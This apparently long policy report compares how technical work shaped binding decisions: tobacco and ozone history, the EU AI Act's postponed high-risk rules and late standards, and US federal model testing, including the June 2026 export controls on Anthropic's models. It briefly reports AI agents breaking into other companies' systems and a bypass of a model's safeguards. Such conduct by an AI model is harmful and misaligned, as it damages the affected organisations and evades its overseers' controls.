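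University scientists did the research, and much of it was competent. But a good deal of it concerned the basic biology of cancer and other diseases, which would do little to settle whether cigarettes were to blame, and the industry's lawyers helped choose some projects. Meanwhile the companies kept telling the public that the question was open. The manufacturer Brown & Williamson described the strategy in a 1969 memo: "Doubt is our product". In 1998 the companies agreed to close the Council as part of a legal settlement with American states. In 2006 a federal judge, Gladys Kessler, ruled that the companies had broken the law against racketeering by deceiving the public about the dangers of smoking.

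The companies' intentions are in little doubt, but it is harder to say how far the research itself delayed legislation. About four in ten American adults smoked in the mid-1960s, and members of Congress from tobacco-growing states had strong reasons to resist controls even without the research.

A second technical body studied the same question at the same time but behaved quite differently. In 1962 the US Surgeon General, the government's chief spokesman on public health, appointed a committee of ten scientists. He let the tobacco industry, among others, strike names from the list of candidates, which made it hard for the companies to call the committee biased. In January 1964, after little more than a year's work, the committee reported that smoking causes lung cancer in men.

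That June, the Federal Trade Commission, which already had the power to act against deceptive advertising, issued a rule requiring strong warnings on packets and in advertisements. Congress overrode it in July 1965 with a weaker law, which required a warning only on packets and barred the Commission from requiring one in advertisements for several years. A binding decision thus came within 18 months of the report, but the industry had lobbied successfully for the weaker terms after the scientific committee gave its answer.

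### What separates the three cases

| | Acid rain programme | Ozone panels | Tobacco industry's research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who controlled the body | Federal agencies, under a president who opposed new controls until 1989 | The governments that had joined the treaty | The cigarette companies |
| Deadline | Ten years, with assessments due along the way; the first was about two years late | One year for each report, and a review at least every four years | None |
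| Did a decision procedure await its report? | No | Yes: governments could tighten existing limits at their next meeting | No |
| Binding decision | Controls in 1990, before the final assessment | Limits from 1987, with major tightening in 1990 and 1992 | A mild warning label in 1965, prompted by a different committee |

The tobacco case shows most clearly that it matters who controls the research. The companies paying for it would lose money if it reached a firm conclusion, and nobody outside the industry could make them finish. But government control does not guarantee speed, since the acid rain programme answered to an administration that preferred to wait.

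Deadlines had limited effect. NAPAP repeatedly missed the statutory deadline for its annual reports, apparently without penalty. The Surgeon General's committee finished quickly even though no procedure had been set up for making decisions based on its work, although an existing regulator was ready to use the result.

The ozone panels had a timetable and somebody obliged to take up their reports. The comparison between the adjustment and the amendment in London partly supports the idea that this procedure leads to binding decisions. However, governments had already accepted limits on CFCs before the panels first met, and tightening an existing limit is an easier vote than imposing the first one. The acid rain programme never had that advantage. Three cases that differ in so many other ways can't show how much of the ozone treaty's success came from its procedure.

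They are also famous cases, and famous cases make a poor sample. People remember tobacco because lawsuits exposed the companies' private papers, and they remember ozone because the treaty worked. Few historians study a commission that reported on time and led to a dull but useful statute, or one that was forgotten. Critics of evidence-based AI policy cite tobacco, and admirers of expert panels could cite ozone, but both are extreme cases. Wolanin's 99 commissions are a fairer sample, but they advised presidents half a century ago, and the figures that Hagenstein reports don't include how long the decisions took.

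## The European Union's postponed rules for high-risk AI

In July 2026 the EU's legislators postponed the AI Act's rules for high-risk AI systems. They gave late technical standards as one of their reasons in the text of the amending law. Legislators seldom put in writing that a law has to wait for experts to finish their work.

The rules cover two groups of systems. The first is stand-alone systems used for sensitive purposes. The European Commission's *AI Act* gives examples, including software that sorts job applications, scores exams or helps decide who gets a loan. The second is AI that is a safety component of a product the EU already regulates, such as a surgical robot. Providers of both must manage risks, check their training data, keep logs, allow for human oversight and make their systems suitably accurate and secure. The original Act set these duties to start on 2 August 2026 for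 stand-alone systems and on 2 August 2027 for AI in regulated products.

### How the standards fell behind

The European standards organisations CEN and CENELEC set up JTC 21, their joint AI committee, in June 2021. In May 2023 the Commission asked them for standards on ten subjects, including risk management, data quality, human oversight and cybersecurity. It wanted these by April 2025, about 15 months before companies would need them. Legislators were still negotiating the Act, so for the first year the committee was writing standards for a law whose wording could change.

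By September 2024, CEN and CENELEC were reporting "significant delays", according to the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025). In February 2025, about a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts. The Commission later told the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, that the officials had found problems with the standards' level of detail, structure and scope, and with how they fitted together. The Commission also ruled out using an existing international standard on managing AI, ISO/IEC 42001, as a short cut, because it concluded that the standard's idea of risk differed fundamentally from the Act's.

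CEN and CENELEC missed the April 2025 deadline. On 23 June the Commission issued a new request with a deadline of 31 August, explaining that the subject was complex and novel. The request also gave the organisations two months to submit an updated work plan, so the plan was due only about a week before the standards themselves. This schedule seems unrealistic. CEN and CENELEC missed the August deadline as well, according to a timeline in European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026.

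The original timetable was not much more realistic. A European standard takes about six years on average, according to Commission figures reported by Prompt Media (2026), but the May 2023 request allowed less than two. JTC 21's drafts also have to go through a public enquiry and a formal vote of the national standards bodies. The committee's first finished standard reached the Official Journal about 41 months after the request, which is faster than average but still more than two months too late for August 2026. Much of the responsibility lies with the people who set the timetable, because they made the law's smooth start depend on a committee working at about three times the usual speed.

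### From a moving start date to a fixed one

On 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law that was part of a wider programme to lighten regulation. Accounts of the delay often confuse the arrangement the Commission proposed with the different one legislators adopted.

Under the proposal, the Commission would first have confirmed that companies had enough help to comply, in the form of harmonised standards, common specifications (technical rules that the Commission writes itself) or official guidelines. The rules would have applied to stand-alone systems six months after the confirmation and to AI in regulated products 12 months after it. CMS's *Digital omnibus on AI* explains that even if the confirmation came late or never, the rules would have applied to stand-alone systems from 2 December 2027 and to AI in regulated products from 2 August 2028.

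If the Commission had confirmed on 1 October 2026 that enough help with compliance was available, providers of stand-alone systems would have had to comply from 1 April 2027, and providers of AI in regulated products from 1 October 2027. According to the *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), which the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) coordinates for a JTC 21 task group, companies would have to apply the rules only once the necessary tools and standards were in place. That would have been true only until the final dates, when the rules would have applied even without those tools and standards.

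Companies disliked not knowing when the rules would start. CADE's *EU's Digital Omnibus proposes major delay to AI Act high-risk rules* called the proposed date a moving target and added that if negotiations ran past August 2026, the original rules would take effect in the meantime.

According to itcko's *EU AI Omnibus*, the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the national governments, reached a political agreement on 7 May 2026. They removed the need for the Commission's confirmation and kept the final dates as fixed dates. Parliament approved the text on 16 June and the Council on 29 June. It entered into force on 27 July, six days before the original rules for stand-alone systems would have applied.

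The delay is 16 months for stand-alone systems and 12 months for AI in regulated products, the longest that the Commission's proposal would have allowed. In return, companies got certainty about the start dates, which no longer legally depend on the unfinished standards. The rules for stand-alone systems will apply from 2 December 2027 even if JTC 21 finishes nothing more by then.

Fixed dates probably also give the companies on the committee more reason to finish the standard promptly. Under the proposal, a finished standard could have made the rules apply sooner, so a company that disliked the rules had a reason to work slowly, though the Commission could have limited this by relying on its own guidelines. With a fixed date, a late standard only deprives companies of help they will need, unless they expect legislators to postpone the rules again.

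For some systems, the delay will last much longer than 16 months. The Act has a grace period for types of high-risk system that are already on the market when the rules begin. According to the law firm Cooley, providers can keep selling such a system without new obligations as long as its design doesn't change significantly. A hiring tool launched in January 2027 would have had to comply immediately under the original timetable, but under the new one it is exempt unless its provider significantly changes its design. Systems intended for public authorities have a separate deadline of August 2030.

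### Other causes of the delay

The recitals of *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the adopted Omnibus, attribute the delay to late standards, common specifications and guidance, and to the slow creation of national authorities. EU countries had to appoint regulators to enforce the high-risk rules and approve organisations to certify some systems before sale, and many were behind. The Omnibus also gave them an extra year to open "regulatory sandboxes", supervised programmes in which companies can test AI systems. This suggests that national administrations were struggling with more than missing standards.

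Still, the Commission's proposal made the start date depend only on standards, common specifications or guidelines, not on those authorities. The rules could have started six months after a set of guidelines appeared, even if no one was there to enforce them. That would have made little sense if missing regulators had been the main obstacle, so the lack of technical help seems to have been the more important reason, at least for the Commission.

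JTC 21 was responsible for only part of that help. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) lists 12 sets of guidelines that the Commission was still preparing nine months before the rules were due. One was to explain which systems counted as high-risk, so a company unsure whether the rules applied to it was waiting for the Commission, regardless of JTC 21's work.

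The Commission could also have written common specifications. CEN and CENELEC's missed deadline met one of the legal conditions for doing so. In February 2026, however, the Commission told the Ombudsman that it was "concerned" by the delay but had no plans to write them. It said it might fill the gaps with guidance and would reconsider common specifications if the finished standards were inadequate. It also said it valued how standards reflect a consensus of industry and society.

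This was a choice, though common specifications might not have been enough to keep the original date. The Commission would have had to cover ten difficult subjects in less than a year, and it might not have been free to copy JTC 21's drafts, because CEN and CENELEC hold the rights to exploit what their experts contribute. But the Commission had known about "significant delays" since September 2024. If it had started then, it would have had nearly two years, although the missed deadline that made common specifications legally possible came later.

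Cooley reports that industry and member states had meanwhile raised serious concerns about the pace of implementation. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, asked for a two-year pause. The Commission refused, but in November it proposed a delay, after CEN and CENELEC had missed their second deadline. The missing standards may have given companies an argument that was hard to refuse. The order of events fits that explanation but doesn't prove it, because the Commission's wider deregulation programme was also gathering pace in those months.

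The contents of the Omnibus are better evidence that standards were not the only reason for it. Legislators also softened a duty on companies to ensure their staff understand AI, and they extended privileges for small firms to somewhat larger ones. Neither change had anything to do with JTC 21. The Commission estimated that its whole proposal would save between €297 million and €433 million.

Legislators also postponed duties that did not depend on the missing standards. The Commission's request covered the technical requirements for high-risk systems, quality management and conformity assessment. The postponed part of the Act also includes duties on organisations that use these systems. Employers, for example, must tell workers before using a high-risk system on them, which they can do without a technical standard. Legislators could have used Casper and colleagues' distinction to delay only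 the requirements that needed technical detail and let simple disclosure duties start on time.

The Commission did not publish an impact assessment comparing such alternatives. It called the amendments "technical in nature" and said there were no policy options it could meaningfully test. That is difficult to accept, because it could have split the duties, or started the rules on time but delayed fines for a year, as the Act already did for general-purpose models.

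### Who writes the standards

The campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory counted 143 members of JTC 21, of whom 54 represented companies and 24 consultancies, according to Euronews (2025). These 78 people made up 55% of the committee. Almost a quarter of them came from American companies, including four each from Microsoft and IBM. Civil society representatives made up 9% of the committee.

The Commission, however, told the Ombudsman that civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the experts in a March 2025 questionnaire. Both counts could be right. If the consultants described themselves as independent, company representatives would be only 38% of Corporate Europe Observatory's total. The questionnaire also covered the committee's working groups, whose members may differ from those the campaigners counted.

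Outsiders can't easily settle the matter. The questionnaire results are on an online platform that requires a login. The platform's membership list shows which national standards body appointed each expert but not who employs them, and the code of conduct restricts participants from revealing one another's affiliations. The Commission told Corporate Europe Observatory in August 2025 that it held no documents showing the experts' affiliations, although seven of its officials were registered as observers on the committee.

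Corporate Europe Observatory's *Bias baked in* (2025) argues that standard-setting is political as well as technical. For example, a standard on hiring software might test whether it selects men and women at the same rate, or whether it has the same error rate for both. Software can pass one test and fail the other. Engineers can measure both, but they can't determine from technical expertise alone which one the law should require.

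In January 2025 the European Commission (2025) replied to the group that CEN and CENELEC are private bodies and that it "is not responsible for the content they produce". It could only endorse or reject a finished standard. By February 2026 it was emphasizing its own role more, accepting that EU case law requires it to monitor the standards work in detail and pointing out that its officials attend meetings and advise on the law.

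The Commission also defended the companies' presence, arguing that turning legal requirements into specifications takes industry expertise and that companies are the main users of those specifications. Corporate Europe Observatory wanted rules like those for the Commission's own expert groups, whose members must declare that they have no conflict of interest. Such a rule would bar anyone who works for an AI provider from JTC 21. That is a fair objection to the conflict rule, but it doesn't explain why the committee can't publish its members' employers. The Commission replied that someone would have to assess how disclosure would affect CEN and CENELEC's business model.

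A small-business association leads the committee's working group responsible for the standards on risk management, quality management and conformity assessment, and the European Trade Union Confederation has led a task group on inclusiveness since 2023. The EU helps pay for consumer, environmental and trade union representatives, but the Commission acknowledges that they still struggle with the cost and length of the process. Delays may therefore add to the advantage that large companies already have.

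Corporate Europe Observatory took its complaint to the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, in July 2025, and she opened an inquiry that September. The EU's highest court had already ruled that the public interest requires access to finished harmonised standards. She noted in an April 2026 letter, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, that the court had not decided whether the same applies to agendas, minutes and lists of participants. The Commission argues that drafts have no legal effect and that releasing preparatory documents would harm CEN and CENELEC commercially. It also points out that anyone can comment on a draft during the public enquiry.

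The European Ombudsman closed the inquiry on 25 November without finding maladministration (European Ombudsman, case record, 2026). Two days later, in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), she still asked the Commission for more transparency in the process. The Commission has no legal duty to comply.

None of this evidence shows that companies deliberately slowed the standards down. A large provider might welcome a delay, while a small one might be eager for a finished standard to follow. The minutes could show whether particular members kept reopening agreed text or whether everyone was struggling with a hard subject. While the minutes stay confidential, neither the critics nor the Commission can convincingly show whether companies caused the delay.

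### Rules in the same law that started on time

Legislators did not postpone the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models, although the code of practice explaining them was also late. Independent experts began leading the drafting in autumn 2024, with about a thousand participants, under the supervision of the Commission's AI Office. They published three drafts and delivered the final code on 10 July 2025, ten weeks after the 2 May deadline. The Commission and the board of national representatives endorsed it on 1 August, and the duties applied the next day.

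Late technical work therefore doesn't automatically delay a rule, even within the same law. But the code was finished just before the duties for general-purpose models began, whereas none of the high-risk standards was ready by August 2026. The model duties were also easier to introduce because they affect far fewer companies, the AI Office supervises them centrally, and providers don't need outside certification before they release a model. The Commission couldn't fine these providers until August 2026, and those with models already on the market had until August 2027 to comply.

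The drafting procedure probably made a difference too. The code took less than a year, while the first high-risk standard took more than three. The code's drafters consulted widely but did not need a formal vote of national standards bodies. Working quickly may have had drawbacks, since the Ombudsman opened a separate inquiry into possible gaps between the Act and the code, including on reporting energy consumption, according to The Brussels Times' *Complaints to EU Ombudsman surge as AI chatbots reshape watchdog's role*.

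Standards for general-purpose models are even further behind. By October 2026 the Commission had not yet requested any, according to European Parliament Research, even though providers' duties had applied for more than a year.

The table compares the high-risk rules with other parts of the Act, using the dates that Cooley gives.

| Rule | Original start | Start after the Omnibus | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
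| High-risk rules for stand-alone systems | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 | 16 months later |
| High-risk rules for AI in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 | 12 months later |
| Duty on each EU country to have a regulatory sandbox | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2027 | 12 months later |
| Machine-readable marking of AI-generated content, for systems already on the market | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 | 4 months later |
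| The same marking duty, for new systems | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2026 | None |
| Duties for general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | 2 August 2025 | None |
| Ban on AI "nudification" apps and AI-generated child sexual abuse material | Not in the original Act | 2 December 2026 | New rule |

Legislators added the ban in the last row during the negotiations; the Commission had not proposed it in November 2025. It applied just over four months after the Omnibus entered into force. It covers apps designed to make such images and also other systems that can foreseeably produce them, whose providers must have "reasonable and adequate" safeguards. The recitals measure these safeguards against the state of the art, but no harmonised standard defines "adequate". Legislators were evidently willing to impose a technically vague duty at short notice when they felt strongly about the harm. However,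 the ban is much narrower than the high-risk rules, and hardly anyone was prepared to oppose it publicly.

### The first standard and the plan for faster ones

On 19 October 2026 the Commission announced that it had cited the first harmonised standard for the AI Act, according to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada*. The standard, EN 18286:2026, covers quality management. Companies that follow it are presumed to conform with Article 17 of the Act, according to Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026).

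Article 17 concerns how a provider organises its work, for instance who is responsible for compliance and which procedures it follows for testing a system. It doesn't set the technical requirements for the system itself. A company could follow EN 18286 fully and still have no official benchmark for how accurate its product must be. JTC 21 was still developing the other standards in October. The Commission's request expires on 28 February 2027, nine months before the rules for stand-alone systems apply, so the Commission may have to extend it.

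Also in October 2026, the Commission proposed a reform of European standardisation that would cut the average time for a standard from about six years to four. Prompt Media reports that the proposal would set clearer deadlines, make wider use of outside specifications and, in urgent or very specialised cases, involve other standards organisations. It would also strengthen the rules on transparency and on participation by small firms, civil society, academics and public authorities.

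With a four-year average, the standards requested in May 2023 would have been ready around May 2027, nine months after the AI Act's high-risk rules were originally due to start. The reform would also let companies use some interim results to demonstrate compliance before a standard is complete, which might have helped more. For AI, this could have meant relying on the parts of a draft that the committee had already agreed, if the Commission considered them good enough. Parliament and the Council still have to approve the reform, so it may come too late to help with the remaining AI standards.

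### Answers to the four questions

**Was a binding decision promised or scheduled?** Yes, a statute set the dates, but they were probably unrealistic from the start. The full 16 months may therefore overstate how much JTC 21 delayed rules that could otherwise have worked.

In the law that postponed the rules, EU lawmakers cited unfinished technical work as a reason for the delay, and that work was in fact late. They also cited missing national authorities. Part of the unfinished technical work was the Commission's own guidance.

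The nudification ban, which did not depend on technical standards, moved sooner than the high-risk rules, but it is a weak comparison because it is so narrow and popular. The duties for general-purpose models are closer in subject. They started on time, and although their code of practice was late, it was ready by then. Late standards were probably a major cause of the postponement, but legislators also delayed some high-risk duties that didn't need standards.

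**Was the decision made in the end, and in what form?** Legislators adopted the high-risk rules in 2024 and later postponed their start date, so the case belongs in the row for a rule adopted on time and applied later. They kept most of the requirements, but the longer grace period means more existing systems will be exempt. The new dates are binding, so if the standards are still missing in 2027, legislators would have to pass another amendment to postpone the rules again.

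## Model testing by the United States federal government

The United States has no federal statute requiring developers to submit their models for testing, and no date for one, so it is harder than in the EU to say what technical work could have delayed. In June 2026, however, one developer received a binding federal order within days of a product launch, and the government's own testers seem to have had little to do with it.

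### From the AI Safety Institute to CAISI

The Biden administration announced the AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and put it inside NIST. A few days earlier, President Biden had signed an executive order that told the Commerce Department to make developers of the largest models report their safety test results. For a while the federal government had both a voluntary testing programme and the beginnings of a compulsory reporting scheme. President Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office, in January 2025, but kept the institute.

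The institute's consortium of outside organisations started in February 2024. That August, OpenAI and Anthropic were the first developers to agree to give the institute access to major new models before and after release. In June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Its latest name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, is in line with a presidential order that ends the use of the term "artificial intelligence" in government documents.

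On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. The agreements built on renegotiated versions of its earlier partnerships. By that date CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. The announcement gives no figure for how many of these evaluations led a developer to change or hold back a model.

### What an agreement gives the government

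Under these agreements, government evaluators can test a model before and after its public release and do research with the developer. Developers often provide versions with the safeguards reduced or removed. An ordinary version might refuse to help with a cyberattack, which would hide whether the model was capable of helping. Evaluators can work in classified settings, and specialists from other agencies can join through a task force that CAISI convenes.

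CAISI describes the resulting product improvements as voluntary. A developer doesn't have to sign an agreement, and CAISI can't order a repair or block a release. According to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, nobody in the federal government or at the leading companies is legally required to listen to CAISI. Later in May, the Commerce Department removed the details of the new agreements from its website without explanation.

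CAISI is also small. Transformer puts CAISI's 2026 funding at about $15 million, made up of $10 million from Congress and half of a $10 million loan spread over two years. UK AISI has almost six times as much money and more than three times the staff. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) puts UK AISI's budget at about eight times CAISI's, excluding the loan.

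The difference may affect what the testers find. Transformer reported that the documents OpenAI and Anthropic published with GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities that UK AISI discovered and none that CAISI did. CAISI may have reported problems privately, particularly after classified tests, so the published lists could understate its work.

### The export controls on Anthropic's models

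On 2 June 2026 Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). The order gave officials 60 days to design a voluntary framework for the most capable models. Under it, a developer could ask whether its model counted as a "covered frontier model", give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners received it, and work with officials to choose those partners.

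The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are covered, after classified tests of their hacking abilities. The order does not mention CAISI, and it gives NIST's director only a consultative role. It also rules out reading the framework as authority for mandatory licensing or preclearance.

Disagreement over the programme's terms, rather than unfinished testing methods, seems to have delayed this order. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) attributes a delay of several weeks to infighting over how restrictive and how mandatory the programme should be. *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR, notes that a rejected draft from May would have allowed the government up to 90 days with a model; some industry officials had wanted 14.

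The administration required a licence from Anthropic ten days after signing an order that disclaimed compulsory licensing. Anthropic had released two versions of its newest model on 9 June, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Government and Anthropic* (2026). It released Fable 5, the version with stronger safeguards, to the public and Mythos 5 to a small group of cyber-defenders and infrastructure companies.

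On 12 June Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that it could not give any foreign national access to either model without a licence. This applied to foreigners living in the United States and to the company's own foreign employees. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restriction was necessary, according to Bloomberg's *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Anthropic had no quick way to separate foreign users from American ones, so it switched both models off for everyone.

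| Date in 2026 | Event | Legal effect on developers |
|---|---|---|
| 2 June | Trump orders a voluntary testing framework | None |
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | None |
| 12 June | Lutnick imposes export controls on both models | Anthropic needs a licence to give any foreign national access |
| 26 June | Lutnick exempts approved organisations that use Mythos 5 | The controls on Anthropic otherwise remain |
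| 26 June | OpenAI limits GPT-5.6 to about 20 companies at the government's request | None |
| 30 June | Lutnick withdraws the controls | Anthropic no longer needs a licence |
| 9 July | OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 to the public | None |

Lutnick relied on two legal provisions, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One, in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The other lets the department tell a particular company, in a private "is-informed" letter, that it needs a licence because its product might reach a hostile country's military intelligence service. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) points out that the department often sends such letters about semiconductors bound for China,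 but that no earlier letter was nearly as broad.

Lawyers doubted that the law extended this far, mainly because it is unclear whether using a model over the internet counts as exporting it. When someone in Toronto uses the model, its weights and source code stay on the company's computers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that the rules cover the "release" of technology, and that the department had classified cloud computing as a service outside those rules.

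The government could reply that foreign laboratories can copy a model by training their own on huge numbers of its answers. The essay argues that this reply is weak, because the same rules do not treat giving a foreigner compiled software as an export, even though a skilled engineer can work backwards from it to the source code. Mayer Brown adds that Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that legislators thought the department lacked that power.

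An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June. Lutnick withdrew the controls a week later, which removed most of the practical reason for the lawsuit.

Officials issued the order quickly partly because they skipped steps that might have tied it to evidence. On 18 June two Democrats and two Republicans in the House of Representatives asked Lutnick which technical evaluations supported his decision and who had prepared them. They also asked whether the department had followed the 2018 Act's procedure for identifying an emerging technology, which includes consulting other agencies and notifying the public (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026). Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export-control bureau, told a House hearing in July that no interagency review had taken place and that the law didn't require one,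 according to S&P Global (2026).

### How much CAISI's testing counted

The episode began when Amazon warned that its researchers had found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. Accounts of the following days conflict. A source familiar with Anthropic told Fortune that the company had 90 minutes to withdraw its newest model and had heard nothing earlier about a national security threat (*How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*, 2026). According to the administration, Anthropic failed to take the concerns seriously (Axios, *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*, 2026).

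CAISI seems to have tested Mythos only days before Anthropic switched it off, and officials reportedly briefed CAISI's director, Chris Fall, on the model's abilities. Transformer nevertheless concludes that the tests had little influence. It describes the decision as resulting from a struggle among people with access to the president, including his chief of staff, the treasury secretary, the investor David Sacks and several business leaders.

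Kessler denied to Congress that the order rested on a phone call and said it came from an evaluation of the risks. When members asked whether his own bureau had done that evaluation, he said the job belonged elsewhere in the department and named CAISI. But Lutnick credited an evaluation by Kessler's bureau when he withdrew the controls, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026). The bureau may have assessed the risk of the models reaching hostile users while CAISI assessed what the models could do. The department has not published either assessment.

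Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) disputes that the technical evidence justified the order. The company says the government gave it only verbal evidence of a narrow bypass, which exposed a few minor software flaws that other public models could also find. It also says that the US government, UK AISI and others tested Fable's safeguards before launch and found no method that defeated them broadly. Anthropic had an interest in playing the problem down, but Lutnick's letter included no technical findings to counter its account.

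Fall held technical meetings with Anthropic and administration officials on the Monday after the order, so CAISI helped with the aftermath. According to DW, Lutnick lifted the controls after Anthropic agreed, among other things, to look for security risks and address them proactively. It seems most likely that CAISI was involved but did not drive the decision. The government did not have to wait for CAISI's findings, whatever they were.

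### The delay to GPT-5.6

CAISI had a larger role in the release of OpenAI's GPT-5.6, although this time the government imposed nothing. In late June two White House offices, one for cybersecurity and one for science policy, asked OpenAI to release the model to a small group of customers first. Axios reported that the government had never before asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. A source told Axios that officials made the request because GPT-5.6 had abilities similar to those of Mythos.

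OpenAI complied on 26 June. According to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026), about 20 companies got access, all with government approval. OpenAI said it did not want such limits to become the long-term default because they kept the best tools from users, including people who defend computer networks. CAISI then did more testing while OpenAI's technical experts stayed in Washington to answer questions. The public got the model on 9 July, 13 days after the limited release.

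Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the administration had given OpenAI a "green light". A White House official rejected that description, saying that companies needed no permission and the timing was entirely up to them. The official was legally correct, but the government had just forced an OpenAI rival's models off the market. Kessler later told Congress that companies now knew his bureau had tools to limit a model's spread if they didn't follow the voluntary route.

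This was closer to compulsion than "voluntary" suggests, but it was still not a binding decision. OpenAI could have refused without breaking any law, and the next developer has no published test to pass. In this case, technical work delayed a product rather than a rule. OpenAI had also complained that it was operating before officials had finished the standards Trump's June order called for, so the lack of a framework was a problem for the company as well as the government.

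### Less publication and closer White House control

In June the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments of models, according to Transformer. The Associated Press reported that members of Congress began asking in August why publication had stopped, and that CAISI had not resumed it by 8 November. Campaigners for a law therefore can't use CAISI's findings the way they could use the official figures on toxic emissions.

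CAISI has also struggled to keep a director. In April the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he started. Fall replaced him and resigned after three months. The Commerce Department gave no reason, according to Financial Express' *Who is Arvind Raman?* (2026). Raman, who runs NIST, also became acting director, and the centre still had no permanent head in November.

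The White House has taken more control. In about April, Lutnick invited its science and cybersecurity chiefs, Michael Kratsios and Sean Cairncross, to help manage the centre. In October the administration planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House to report to the two men, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). The following month, two former government officials told the Associated Press that CAISI officials had recently been instructed to report informally to a White House office.

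Critics fear that political appointees could now soften or suppress the centre's findings to please the industry. Others think that being closer to the president could bring it more attention and money. Both could happen. Events in June showed that good technical staff have little influence when decision-makers don't consult them, so that closeness might help CAISI influence individual decisions even as it makes its findings less independent.

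### The voluntary accord and the reports to come

Trump and the leaders of six companies (Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia) signed a one-page accord on 29 September 2026, after AI agents broke into other companies' systems. Each company agreed to monitor its models during training and use, have an internal team check those controls, hire an independent external auditor and set up an independent board committee to make sure problems are fixed. NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control': Trump, Tech Leaders Sign AI Agreement* (2026) notes that the accord has no penalties and does not specify who chooses the auditors or what standards they apply.

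Trump called the accord "morally binding". Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, quote the accord's only reference to legislation, a remark that it could eventually be sensible to write the companies' promises into law. The accord sets no date for this and no condition that would oblige anyone to begin. By early November the administration had not explained how it would check whether companies were keeping their promises.

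The administration's main argument for voluntary measures is that binding ones would slow an industry the United States leads. On the day of the accord, Trump said he would never stifle the technology's growth and that the country already had regulation through the Justice Department and the FBI, according to Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). Criminal law covers using AI to break into a computer, but it mostly takes effect after the damage is done. Kessler argued more generally to Congress that more regulation does not necessarily mean more national security.

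The voluntary approach brought OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI into federal testing without a statute, and officials can change it much faster than Congress can change a law. But the June order undermines the claim that the voluntary approach spares companies from heavy-handed government, because Anthropic lost two commercial products overnight under unpublished criteria. The company said it would accept a government power to block unsafe releases if a statute made the process fair, transparent and technically grounded. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, objected that major policies increasingly took the form of private letters to single companies. Keith Self, a Republican on the committee, asked whether Congress should examine the bureau's policies before paying for more enforcement.

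Critics of the accord worry instead that the government will do too little. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice told the Associated Press that letting laboratories police their own models weakens independent checks. Logan Koepke of Upturn, a technology nonprofit, asked what role was left for government testers if companies were also setting up internal evaluators or hiring outside ones, a question the accord does not answer.

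On 4 October the president announced a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, as Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reported. According to charter details that Hindustan Times' *US intelligence chief Jay Clayton named Trump's AI czar* relays from *The Wall Street Journal*, the force has 120 days to report on the risks and opportunities of AI, but may take longer if needed. The 120-day period would end about 1 February 2027 if it began with the announcement.

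The charter calls for ways to strengthen the federal response to AI incidents under existing authorities, and officials expect industry to remain the main manager of risk, so a proposal for a new licensing law would be surprising. Clayton said he expected "mechanisms" to emerge from discussion, as in other industries, but he was mainly concerned about letting an adversary get ahead.

Trump has also commissioned a report on AI risks from his Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, which Sacks co-chairs. The White House mentioned the report in a statement to the Associated Press in early November, but the part the AP quoted included no publication date or any decision that would follow. The report could still become a reason to delay binding rules, but the administration had been rejecting such rules for months before work on it began.

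### Bills in Congress

The AI Security and Innovation Act would write CAISI into law and give it up to $20 million a year. In the last week of June 2026, the House Science Committee held a markup, a meeting where members consider a bill and can amend it. Some members wanted more money, but a House rule prevented the bill from exceeding a ceiling set by the Appropriations Committee. The bill had not passed when Transformer described it in July.

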